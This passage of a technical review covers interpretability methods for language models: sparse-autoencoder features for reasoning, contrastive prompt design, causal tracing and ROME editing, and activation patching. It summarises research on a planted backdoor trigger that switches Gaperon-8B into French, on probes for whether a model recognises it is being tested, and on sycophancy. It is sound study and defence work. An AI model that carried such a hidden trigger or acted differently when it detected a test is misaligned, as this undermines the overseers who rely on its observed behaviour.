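The range of 45% to 90% therefore includes small effects. A feature whose activation rises by a fifth of a standard deviation is sensitive to certain words, but may also be sensitive to much else. In one configuration of Gemma-3-12B, inserting tokens raised the average activation from 417 to 550, close to the average of 558 on reasoning text. The median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text. The result is convincing for features with large increases, which make up about 44% of candidates in the main configurations, but much less convincing for the Gemma-2 models.

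For features that didn't respond to inserted tokens, Ma and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to search for counterexamples. It proposed a pattern the feature might be detecting, then wrote non-reasoning text that fit the pattern and paraphrases of reasoning text that avoided it. Non-reasoning text counted as a success if it brought the feature above half its maximum activation on reasoning text, and a paraphrase counted if the feature stayed below 5% of that maximum. The search ran for up to ten rounds and could stop after three successes of each kind.

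None of the 248 features tested in the main configurations passed. One feature had been active on worked arithmetic and plans for solving technical problems. It also responded to instructions for wrapping china plates separately, but not to a paraphrase that still included the calculation of the time from 10:30 to noon. Ma and colleagues concluded that it detects language for splitting a task into separate steps.

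This test is very strict. A few counterexamples found by deliberate search don't show how often a feature is wrong on ordinary text, and someone could reasonably say that planning how to pack china *is* reasoning. A positive control, a feature known to track some abstract property, would also help by showing that such a feature can pass. A 64-token passage is also too short to contain much of a long argument.

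Other results suggest the same, though. In the Gemma-3 models, the lists of 100 candidates from the two reasoning datasets shared only 11 to 32 features, whereas features for general reasoning should appear on both. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) reports that suppressing three features it links to reasoning also sharply reduced mathematical formatting in the model's answers. The paper concludes that the same features serve both reasoning and formatting, but features that mainly control formatting could also produce this result.

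Lin and colleagues made the paraphrase test more graded by adding a control. They measured how much of a feature's activation remained after a paraphrase, then subtracted how much remained when they shuffled the original tokens. Features that drew on a wider stretch of text tended to score higher, although the correlation was weak (0.27). These features also responded less to inserted tokens, with correlations between −0.39 and −0.46. So features seem to differ in how much they depend on particular words.

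### Does sparsity favour surface cues?

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why SAEs might pick up typical words rather than reasoning. Suppose that an activation on reasoning text is

$$h = a v_1 + b g.$$

The direction $v_1$ represents a stable cue, such as the word "wait". The vector $g$ represents everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, and is random noise spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions. An SAE is trained to reproduce $h$, with a penalty of $\lambda$ times the total size of its feature activations. If its features match these directions exactly, the best solution moves every coordinate towards zero by $\lambda/2$, and sets any coordinate smaller than $\lambda/2$ in magnitude to zero.

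The cue is one large coordinate, so it survives as $a - \lambda/2$. The rest consists of many small coordinates, each with a typical size of $b/\sqrt{k-1}$, and most of them disappear. Ma and colleagues prove that the expected squared length of what remains is at most

$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}.$$

For example, let $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, with 100 directions of variation. The cue keeps 80% of its size, or 64% of its squared length. The other coordinates are typically about 0.1, half the threshold of 0.2, and keep at most 5.4% of their combined squared length.

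The argument depends on the SAE already having the right directions, so it covers how an SAE encodes an activation but not how it learns its features. It also depends on reasoning having no stable direction. If the model had one direction for "I am abandoning this plan", the SAE would keep it as easily as it keeps the cue. And because $g$ averages to zero, subtracting plain averages would also leave only the cue, even without an SAE or sparsity. The theorem therefore shows how an SAE could keep cues but not reasoning if reasoning is spread out in this way, but it doesn't show that reasoning is spread out. Ma and colleagues call the model simplified and its value motivational, and they don't rule out that reasoning is distributed over many features.

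### Features for longer stretches of text

The SAEs in these tests encode one token at a time, which may be part of the problem. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, trained SAEs on activations averaged over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens and compared them with two token-level SAEs for the same model. In one test, they looked for backtracking, where someone revises an earlier choice after meeting an obstacle. For each SAE, they chose the feature that best detected backtracking and set its threshold so that it gave false alarms on at most 5% of ordinary documents. They then had a language model write two versions of each of 100 new passages. One version kept the backtracking but removed the words that usually signal it, and the other kept such words but removed the backtracking.

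Without the cues, the feature from one chunk-level SAE still detected 66% of the backtracking passages, while the features from both token-level SAEs detected under 5%. This is evidence against the idea that sparse features can only find typical words. It doesn't contradict Ma and colleagues' findings, because they tested token-level SAEs.

The comparison favours the chunk-level SAEs, however, because the rewritten passages without cues avoided words that had activated the token-level features, while the passages without backtracking kept them. Wang and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that people searching for examples of reasoning would want to find passages without obvious cue words. Results across all five kinds of reasoning tested were also less dramatic. The overall score averages the detection rate on passages without cues and the rejection rate on passages with only cues,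 so a feature that never activates would get 50%. Three versions of another chunk-level SAE scored 59% to 64%, against 47% and 26% for the token-level ones. The test measures whether a feature detects backtracking, not whether the model uses that feature to backtrack.

*Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) also finds an advantage for larger units. Features that describe a whole reasoning step predict properties of the step that token-level features mostly can't. But the properties they predict almost perfectly, the step's length and first token, are surface properties.

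### Building better pairs

The simplest improvement is to change as little as possible between prompts. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) has an AI agent write 25 pairs of sentences that differ only in the token that carries the concept, and record the activation at that token. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) builds contrasting lists of clues for a target word and filters out common mistakes. "Bank" can't be a clue for "bank", and "teaching" can't be a clue for "teacher". The contrasting word can't be a near-synonym, because the difference would then vanish, and the two lists must have the same style.

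Small edits have a limit, because if the same word always carries the concept, the difference includes the word as well. And no single word turns a text without reasoning into one with it. In such cases researchers can use a crossed design, which varies the property and the suspected confound separately. Let $m_{11}$ be a component's mean activation on texts with both reasoning and cue words, $m_{10}$ on texts with reasoning only, $m_{01}$ on texts with cue words only, and $m_{00}$ on texts with neither. The usual comparison splits into two parts:

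$$m_{11} - m_{00} = \underbrace{\tfrac12\left[(m_{11}-m_{01})+(m_{10}-m_{00})\right]}_{\text{effect of reasoning}} + \underbrace{\tfrac12\left[(m_{11}-m_{10})+(m_{01}-m_{00})\right]}_{\text{effect of cue words}}.$$

A feature that detects only the cue might have means of 5, 0, 5 and 0, in that order. The usual comparison gives a difference of 5, but the effect of reasoning is 0 and the effect of the cue is 5. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) applies the same idea to arithmetic by pairing prompts that have the same answer but need different operations, such as an addition and a multiplication that both give 9.

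Researchers should also vary the wording of the prompts. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied directions that are supposed to show whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Noël wrote six ways of announcing a test and six ways of presenting ordinary use, combined them into 36 pairs, and put the same tasks inside each. Directions from the same pair of wordings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Directions from different pairs had a similarity of only 0.37.

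The wording of the prompts for ordinary use could reverse a conclusion. Across four sizes of one model, the correlation between size and how well the direction detected tests ranged from +0.94 to −0.82, depending on that wording alone. Four models is a very small sample, but the trends for each wording were similar when Noël recomputed them on separate halves of the test items.

A direction can look reliable on new examples and still depend on one choice of wording. Noël estimates that with unlimited test items but one pair of wordings, the reliability of comparisons between models would be 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541. The held-out prompts should therefore use new wordings, preferably by another writer, as in Walsh and Barkett's test. *From Stories to Features* (2026) suggests that some of the dependence on format may be correctable. Changing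 the prompt format moved the vectors for 1,036 concepts, and ten shared directions accounted for 71% to 75% of the movement.

Researchers also need to know how large a difference chance would produce. They can estimate this by randomly reassigning the prompts to the two sets and repeating the whole ranking many times. This check matters most when there are few prompts. If 16,384 independent features had normally distributed activations and no real differences, the largest $d$ would typically be about 0.17 with 1,000 prompts in each set, but more than 2 with eight prompts in each. Selecting the best features and testing them on the same data exaggerates the result further. Nagilla and colleagues scored how cleanly their two groups separated, with a score near 0 for overlapping groups and 1 for perfect separation. The score was 0.005 with all features and 0.79 with only the features they had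 selected for separating those same examples.

Shuffling the labels can't expose a confound, because it removes the difference in wording between the sets along with every other difference. A classifier trained only on the text can expose one by showing how much of the separation comes from wording and format. It also helps to run the same analysis on an untrained copy of the network. If the copy produces an equally convincing list of features, the trained network's list is not evidence of anything it learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that probes, SAEs and even causal analyses can give plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks. Its title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish.

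## Causal tracing: damaging a prompt and restoring one state

Researchers have to intervene on the components picked out by a comparison to learn which ones affect the output. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) did this with a statistical method that splits an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that doesn't.

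Judea Pearl illustrates mediation with a drug that acts on a disease but also gives patients headaches. They take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin affects the disease too. The drug therefore has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin, which is called a mediator. In a language model, an edit to the prompt corresponds to the drug, and a component of the model corresponds to the aspirin.

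Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. Let $y(x, z_{x'})$ be this ratio when the prompt contains the word $x$ and component $z$ has the value it takes with the word $x'$. The three effects are

$$\text{total} = \frac{y(\text{man}, z_{\text{man}})}{y(\text{nurse}, z_{\text{nurse}})} - 1, \qquad \text{direct} = \frac{y(\text{man}, z_{\text{nurse}})}{y(\text{nurse}, z_{\text{nurse}})} - 1, \qquad \text{indirect} = \frac{y(\text{nurse}, z_{\text{man}})}{y(\text{nurse}, z_{\text{nurse}})} - 1.$$

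The total effect here is about 92.6. To measure the indirect effect, the researchers leave "nurse" in the prompt and give the component the value it has with "man". A model can run on the same sentence under any combination of prompt and component value, whereas nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug.

In the toy model, the whole effect of changing the giver's name passes through $A$, and none of it through $B$ or $C$.

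In GPT-2 small, changing the attention weights of 10 heads had as much effect on the bias as changing those of all 144. The separate indirect effects of the neurons, however, added up to only 4.0, while changing all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons reinforce one another, whereas heads work mostly independently.

The measure could produce much of this contrast. Contributions that add in the logits multiply in a ratio of probabilities. If 100 neurons each raise the ratio by 5%, their separate effects sum to 5, but their joint effect is $1.05^{100} - 1$, or about 130. The heads were tested on different sentences, where the total effect was only 0.25. With effects that small, the joint effect almost equals the sum of the separate effects. Vig and colleagues report similar results with other measures, but those also use probabilities rather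 than logits.

### Three runs of the same prompt

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a form of mediation analysis called causal tracing to look for where a model recalls a fact. They ran GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the answer is "Seattle".

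1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and the researchers save its state (the residual stream) at every layer and token.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which are the vectors that enter the first layer. The model now has little information about which building the prompt describes, and usually gets the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, they add noise again, but at one layer and one token they put back the state from the clean run. The model computes everything after that as usual.

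Let $P[o]$ be the probability of the right answer $o$ in the clean run and $P_*[o]$ its probability in the corrupted run. If $h$ is the restored state, then

$$\text{total effect} = P[o] - P_*[o], \qquad \text{indirect effect} = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h}[o] - P_*[o].$$

If the indirect effect equals the total effect, restoring this one state is enough to bring the answer back completely.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that the model knew, with ten samples of noise for each. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean runs and 8.47% in the corrupted ones, and they report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring late states at the prompt's last token had a large effect, which is unsurprising because the model reads its answer from there. The new finding was an earlier site, in the middle layers at the last token of the subject. The average indirect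 effect there peaked at 8.7 points at layer 15, nearly half of the total. (The paper's appendix says that restoring this state brought the probability to 15.0%, which would be a rise of only 6.5 points.)

They also restored MLP and attention outputs separately. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. In both cases they restored ten neighbouring layers at once, because restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect.

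### Freezing the MLP layers

A restored state in an early layer could help recover the correct answer in two ways. The MLP layers above it might use it to look up the fact, or attention might carry it to the end of the prompt without passing through those layers. To separate these possibilities, Meng and colleagues restored a state as before but held the MLP outputs at that token to their values from the corrupted run, so the MLP layers could not respond to the restored state.

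When the MLP outputs were frozen, states in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing the attention outputs in the same way did not produce this difference between layers. This suggests that the early states carry the subject's identity and that the middle MLP layers turn it into something the model can use to answer.

The frozen outputs may add misleading content to the stream, though, because the model computed them from a noisy subject. A low-layer state has more of these outputs added to it than a high-layer state, which could produce part of the same pattern. The attention result is evidence against this explanation, unless noise damages the MLP outputs more than the attention outputs.

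### From carrying a fact to storing it

Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLP layers store facts. In their account, these layers take in a representation of the subject and add its memorised properties to the residual stream, and attention in later layers copies those properties to the end of the prompt. This is a claim about the model's weights, but tracing only changes activations. The state at layer 15 is the sum of everything that earlier layers wrote at that token, so restoring it can bring back a fact that any of them supplied.

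They tested the claim by editing weights. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the second weight matrix $W$ of an MLP layer as a memory that turns keys into values. The key $k_*$ is the average activity of the layer's neurons at the subject's last token. The value $v_*$ is an output that makes the model give a new answer, such as "Paris" for the Space Needle. ROME replaces $W$ with

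$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

Multiplying both sides by $k_*$ gives $\hat W k_* = v_*$, so the edited layer returns the new value for this subject. The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes how the neurons' activities usually vary together. Including it keeps the change to other outputs small.

On 7,500 false facts, ROME made GPT-2 XL prefer the new answer in 100.0% of cases, and in 96.4% with reworded prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the model preferred the original answer 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before the edit. Edits generalised best when made at the subject's last token in the middle layers, peaking at layer 18. This was close to the site that tracing had found, so Meng and colleagues took it as confirmation that these layers store the facts.

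### Testing the claim fact by fact

The results of tracing and editing agreed on average. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether they also agree for individual facts. If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, editing a layer should work better for the facts that tracing places there.

They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and six billion parameters, completes correctly. For each fact and layer, they restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers and measured what share of the lost probability came back, taking the token where this share was highest. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at one layer at a time. If $p$ is the probability of the false answer, their main score for an edit was

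$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}},$$

which is 1 when the edited model is certain of the false answer.

At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. It was close to zero at most layers. Layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

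ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. The large share of variance explained by the choice of layer presumably comes mostly from failures at the last layer. This lack of variation doesn't support the original inference, because editing should not work at almost every layer if a fact has one location that must be edited. Scores on reworded prompts varied much more, and there tracing raised the explained variance only from 27.9% to 30.3%.

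Facts might also be spread over so many layers that every edit changes part of them. Hase and colleagues tested this on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, and tracing added only 0.2 percentage points.

They then changed the editing task to make it more like tracing and tried four editing methods on each version. The last column gives the largest improvement from any of the four.

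| Task | Aim of the edit | Explained variance added by tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Give a false answer | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Give the answer that the model gave with a noisy subject | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make the true answer less likely | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Make the true answer more likely | 1.1 points |
| Fact forcing | Give the true answer even when the subject is noisy | 3.2 points |

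Tracing was most useful for fact forcing, the only task in which the edited model has to recover the answer from a noisy prompt, as it does in tracing. Even for that task, the choice of layer mattered far more than tracing did. The erasure result is the strongest evidence against the idea that tracing shows where a fact is stored, because knowing its location should help most when the aim is to erase it.

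### Why tracing and editing can disagree

Both sets of results can be right, because an edit in one layer can override what another layer contributes. Suppose only layer 15 affects the choice between "Seattle" and "Paris", and it raises Seattle's logit 3 above Paris's. Restoring layer 15's output then brings back the answer "Seattle", so tracing identifies that layer. But if an edit makes layer 6 lower Seattle's logit by 5 relative to Paris's, Seattle ends up 2 below Paris and the model answers "Paris", even though layer 6 did not contribute to the original answer.

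Hase and colleagues suggest something similar: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They find this surprising because rearranging a transformer's layers usually does a lot of damage, so it should matter where information enters the stream. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact, reasoning that changing the order of layers does little damage. Both papers cite the same study of BERT, an earlier language model, for these opposite claims. The distance between the exchanged layers may explain the difference.

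Examples in *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) also suggest that an edit can bypass the original fact instead of replacing it. One example tracks which words rank highest in GPT-2 XL's intermediate states when the model completes "Elon Musk was born in". Normally, words associated with South Africa first reach the top ten at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the answer to Germany, "Germany" was already the top word at layer 24. If the edit had replaced the stored birthplace, the new answer should have appeared at about the same depth as the old one.

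Benz and colleagues also found that rewording a prompt can change which layer tracing selects. For three sentences that call for "Paris" as the location of the Eiffel Tower, tracing selected layers 16, 12 and 20. For two sentences about the Space Needle, it selected layers 18 and 14. These are only a few examples, but if a fact were stored in one layer, rewording the prompt shouldn't change the selected layer.

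In some models, tracing can't identify a separate set of weights to edit. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, a 2026 paper on looped transformers, studies networks that apply the same layers repeatedly. A trace might single out the third pass, but that pass uses the same weights as all the others.

These problems don't make tracing wrong about activations. Hase and colleagues still credit it with showing that the subject's last token matters, and ROME works better on average when it edits there. But a successful edit shows that researchers can control an answer by editing a layer, not that the layer already stored the fact. *Where Identity Lives* (2026), which is about making image-and-text models forget particular people, therefore treats causal involvement and editable storage as separate questions. It combines tracing with tests on the weights, including transplanting them.

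### What noise does to the result

Meng and colleagues set the noise to three times the standard deviation of the model's embeddings. With noise of only one standard deviation, the total effect was very small, so restoring a state could recover little. But strong noise gives the model inputs unlike any it was trained on.

Zhang and Nanda damaged prompts either by adding noise to the subject or by replacing it with another real subject, such as the Colosseum instead of the Eiffel Tower. They then restored the MLP outputs of GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of factual prompts. With noise, the effect of restoration peaked clearly around layer 16, but with replacement this peak nearly disappeared. Across different window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement. Zhang and Nanda don't conclude that the noise results are illusory, and on some arithmetic tasks replacement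 gave the sharper peak.

Part of the gap may arise because noise removes more information than a swap does. The Colosseum and the Eiffel Tower are both famous buildings in European capitals, so swapping one for the other preserves that information. Noise can destroy it, which leaves more for a clean state to restore.

Noise can also make a component look less important than it is, by damaging the later components that would normally use its restored state. On the sentences about Mary and John, GPT-2 small has heads that copy whichever name they attend to. In clean runs, these heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the repeated name with the other one, the heads kept this pattern but switched names. With noise, they split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the earlier heads that direct this attention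 recovered the whole logit difference after a replacement, but only 49% after noise.

### What restoring several layers does

Restoring a window of layers can make an effect look more localised than it is. Suppose that two layers each supply one factor of a product, and noise changes both factors from 1 to 0. Restoring either layer alone leaves the product at 0, but restoring both brings it back to 1. The effect belongs to the two layers together, not to either one alone or to whichever layer is in the middle of the window.

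Zhang and Nanda compared restoring several layers at once with restoring each one separately, for facts in GPT-2 XL. For windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the peak effect of restoring the whole window was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the peak from summing the layers' separate effects. The peak for single layers was fairly weak. Zhang and Nanda suggest that the restored layers may do an important computation together, or that restoring several at once may stop corrupted information from passing between them. They recommend trying single layers first.

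Results are also distorted near the first and last layers, where the window is cut short. Hase and colleagues point out that, with a window of ten, the result for layer 1 comes from restoring layers 1 to 5, while the result for layer 5 comes from restoring layers 1 to 10. Layer 5 therefore has an advantage because more layers are restored. As they narrowed the window, the peaks for individual facts shifted towards the first and last layers. Their findings about editing were nearly the same with windows of five and ten.

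Researchers still use wide windows of layers. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies tracing to models that fill in masked words instead of predicting the next one, and restores the MLP or attention outputs of ten layers at once because a single layer's contribution is too small.

### Searching for components that act together

If components interact, researchers can search for a set with a large joint effect instead of ranking components separately. The difficulty is the number of possible sets: there are about 770 trillion ways to choose 10 heads from 144. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, avoid trying them one by one. They give each component $i$ a dial $m_i$ between 0 and 1, and set its output to

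$$\bar h_i = (1-m_i)\,f_i(\bar g_i) + m_i h_i'.$$

Here $f_i(\bar g_i)$ is what the component would compute from its current input, and $h_i'$ is its output on an altered prompt. If $\ell(m)$ is the joint effect, they adjust all the dials together to minimise

$$\frac{1}{1+\ell(m)} + \lambda_1 \sum_i m_i + \lambda_2 \sum_i m_i(1-m_i).$$

The first term rewards a large effect, the second keeps the set small, and the third pushes every dial towards 0 or 1. The search gradually increases $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ and stops when the set is small enough.

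On sentences that test GPT-2 medium for gender bias, their search took 1.6 minutes to find a set containing 40% of the heads, with an effect of 0.233. Repeatedly adding the best remaining head reached 0.237 but took almost six hours. Taking the heads with the largest individual effects gave 0.205. Interactions between heads therefore matter here, though this simple ranking still gives most of the effect.

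For facts, Yan and colleagues use noise to produce altered activations, insert them into the clean run, and measure how far the right answer's probability falls. Meng and colleagues do the reverse by restoring a state in the damaged run, which tests what can bring the answer back rather than which components can together disrupt it.

### Tracing a planted trigger

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. The developers of Gaperon-8B, a 32-layer model, deliberately trained it to switch from English to French after a certain three-word Latin phrase. Because the trigger is known, the backdoor makes a cleaner test than a fact whose source in training nobody knows.

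Kulumba and colleagues added noise to the trigger's embeddings, restored one part of the model at a time, and measured how much of the preference for French words came back. The results suggested three stages. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather information about the trigger at the last token, with no head responsible for more than about 3% of the effect. The middle layers then pass this information along, and the MLP in the last layer turns it into a preference for French. Restoring that MLP alone recovered about 62% of the preference.

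Corrupting the last token's state at any layer stopped the switch, yet a probe for French classified the states as English in many of the middle and later layers. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal travels at right angles to the model's ordinary direction for French. The probe's failure fits this explanation, but they also found that the direction for French is poorly defined in layers 16 to 29, so those layers may have no definite French direction to compare the signal with.

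They also checked the model's output under noise and found that in 6 of 10 test cases it was degenerate text, such as repeated characters or fragments of code, instead of English. So they repeated the main measurements with common English words in place of the trigger. Most results, including the one for the last MLP, agreed to within about 3 percentage points. But restoring the last token's state at layer 3 recovered 1% of the effect with noise and 47% with ordinary words.

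Kulumba and colleagues say that all their structural claims still hold after the change of method, including that the signal builds up mainly around layers 4 and 5. That is hard to reconcile with the layer 3 result, where ordinary words already gave almost half of the recovery. The last MLP's role seems well supported, but the layer at which the trigger takes effect depends on how they damaged the prompt.

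## Swapping activations between paired prompts

Researchers can take replacement activations from a second ordinary prompt instead of damaging the first with noise. In the running example, the clean prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the corrupted prompt has "Mary gave" in place of "John gave". Researchers run the model on both prompts and save the activations. They then run one prompt again, replace one component's activation with its value from the other prompt, and let the model recompute everything that follows. The change in the output is the component's effect. Testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small takes 144 further runs for each pair.

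Much current practice follows advice from Zhang and Nanda (2023), who compared versions of the method, and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), who wrote a guide to interpreting the results.

### Noising and denoising

Activation patching can go in either direction. Denoising puts a clean activation into the corrupted run and measures how much of the original behaviour returns. Noising puts a corrupted activation into the clean run and measures how much of the behaviour disappears. Let $y(x, a)$ be Mary's logit minus John's when the model reads prompt $x$ and the component has activation $a$. The size of the whole difference between the two runs is

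$$G = y(x_{\text{clean}}, a_{\text{clean}}) - y(x_{\text{corr}}, a_{\text{corr}}),$$

and the two scores are

$$\text{denoising} = \frac{y(x_{\text{corr}}, a_{\text{clean}}) - y(x_{\text{corr}}, a_{\text{corr}})}{G}, \qquad \text{noising} = \frac{y(x_{\text{clean}}, a_{\text{clean}}) - y(x_{\text{clean}}, a_{\text{corr}})}{G}.$$

A score of 0 means the patch didn't change the output, and a score of 1 means it moved the output from one run's value to the other's. Scores can also fall outside this range. For example, a component that works against the right answer gets a negative score.

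Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run, so $G = 6$. Patching one head gives these results:

| | Head's activation is clean | Head's activation is corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 4 | 3 |
| Corrupted prompt | 1 | −2 |

Restoring the head's activation in the corrupted run raises the logit difference from −2 to 1, so the denoising score is $3/6 = 0.5$. The increase is enough to change the model's answer from "John" to "Mary". Corrupting the head in the clean run lowers the logit difference from 4 to 3, so the noising score is $1/6 \approx 0.17$. The model still answers "Mary", which is now about 20 times as probable as "John", down from 55 times.

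The scores differ because the head's effect depends on the rest of the model. Its effect is 3 when everything else is corrupted but only 1 when everything else is clean. If its contribution simply added to the others, the two effects would be equal. Here the rest of the model can make up for most of what the head contributes, so corrupting the head has little effect. The noising score would be the higher one if the head needed other clean components to have any effect. Because effects depend on other components, a score is not a head's share of the total effect, and the scores of all the heads need not add up to 1.

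Heimersheim and Nanda describe denoising as a test of whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising as a test of whether it is necessary to maintain it. A late component can be sufficient in this sense and still depend on earlier ones, because its clean activation already contains their results. In their made-up example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron's clean activation is enough to recover the answer, even though the neuron needs the head to produce that activation. Noising shows that both the head and the neuron are necessary.

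In the Mary and John pair, the labels "clean" and "corrupted" are also partly arbitrary, because both prompts are ordinary sentences of the task. Exchanging the labels turns every denoising experiment into a noising experiment with the same score. Whether the head counts as half sufficient for "Mary" or half necessary for "John" therefore depends on which prompt the researcher calls clean. The labels are less arbitrary when only one prompt requires the behaviour, as when the corrupted prompt contains "Alice gave" and neither name is repeated.

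### A result for one pair

As in the toy model, patching reveals only what differs between the prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "The Colosseum is in". Copying activations from "The Louvre is in" traces how the model handles the landmark, while copying them from an Italian version of the sentence traces how it handles the language. Patching between a prompt about the Colosseum's city and one about its country traces which fact the model retrieves.

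The running pair changes both the name that is the answer and its position in the sentence. The answer is Mary, the first name, when the prompt has "John gave", and John, the second name, when it has "Mary gave". A head could therefore have an effect because it carries the name or because it carries the position. To separate these possibilities, researchers can use "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" as the corrupted prompt. The answer is now John but is still the first name, so a head that carries only the position should have no effect.

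Zhang and Nanda found that the heads they detected in GPT-2 small depended on which names they changed in the prompt. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average for all heads. The heads they were looking for included three that copy the answer to the end of the sentence, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues had called name movers. When they changed the repeated name, every combination of method and metric missed at least two of these three but found two or three of the four heads that direct the name movers' attention. When they changed the first two names, most combinations found all three name movers, and none found the heads that direct their attention.

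This makes sense if the heads have these roles. When unrelated names replace Mary and John, restoring the heads that direct attention can still point the name movers to the right position, but "Mary" is no longer there to copy. The detection rule may also have missed some heads with moderate effects, because a few very strong effects increase the standard deviation and so raise the threshold.

Two corrupted prompts can give different results even when they change the answer in the same way. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, studied multiple-choice questions with lettered options. They made one kind of corrupted prompt by swapping the letters of two options and another by swapping their texts. Either swap gives the right answer a new letter. They then copied the activation after each of these options to the option with the same letter in the other prompt.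 In Llama-3.2-3B, this recovered 94% of the difference for letter swaps but only 18% for text swaps. In Qwen3-8B, it recovered 72% for letter swaps and 91% for text swaps. Which model's activations appear to transfer better therefore depends on the kind of corrupted prompt used.

The template also affects which circuit is found. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for each sentence in the task with two names. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups, depending on whether the indirect object came before or after the other name. In Pythia-160M, they grouped by wording, such as whether the sentence began with "While" or "Then". Name mover head 9.9 appeared in both of GPT-2's groups but received very different signals from earlier components. The method uses a single run and no patching, so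 the dependence on templates isn't just a side effect of swapping activations. However, it counts two circuits as different when the same heads exchange different signals, so the differences look larger than they would if only the lists of heads were compared.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a sharper split when GPT-2 small had to choose between singular and plural verbs. The templates formed two groups, and circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. Averaging over both groups could produce a circuit the model doesn't use for any sentence.

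Heimersheim and Nanda recommend making small changes between paired prompts when exploring, because these narrow down what each component responds to. They recommend a wide range of changes for confirming a hypothesis. They also say that a patching result applies only to the kind of prompts tested.

### What to match

The prompts need to line up token by token, because patching usually copies an activation to the same position in the other run. If one name takes two tokens and the other takes one, every later token shifts by one position, and the patch may put the activation for "gave" where the one for "a" should be. Models split words into tokens differently, so a pair may line up in one model but not in another.

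The paired prompts should also match in format. *CircuitSteer* (2026) selects SAE features by comparing how often they are active on two sets of prompts, then uses them for steering. In one test on Gemma-2-2B, the target prompts were multiple-choice questions that test for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. When ordinary web or Wikipedia text replaced the contrasting questions, the features had no steering effect. This method doesn't select features by patching, but the same problem applies to patching, because a multiple-choice question and an encyclopedia article differ mostly in format.

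Finally, the model should behave as expected on both prompts. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) looked for the components through which a misleading passage changes a model's answer to a factual question. Their clean prompts had a neutral sentence in place of the passage. They kept only questions that all four models answered correctly with the neutral sentence, and then, for each model, only those where the passage changed the answer to the one it supported. This filter ensures there is an effect to trace, but it means the results describe successful persuasion and may not explain why persuasion fails.

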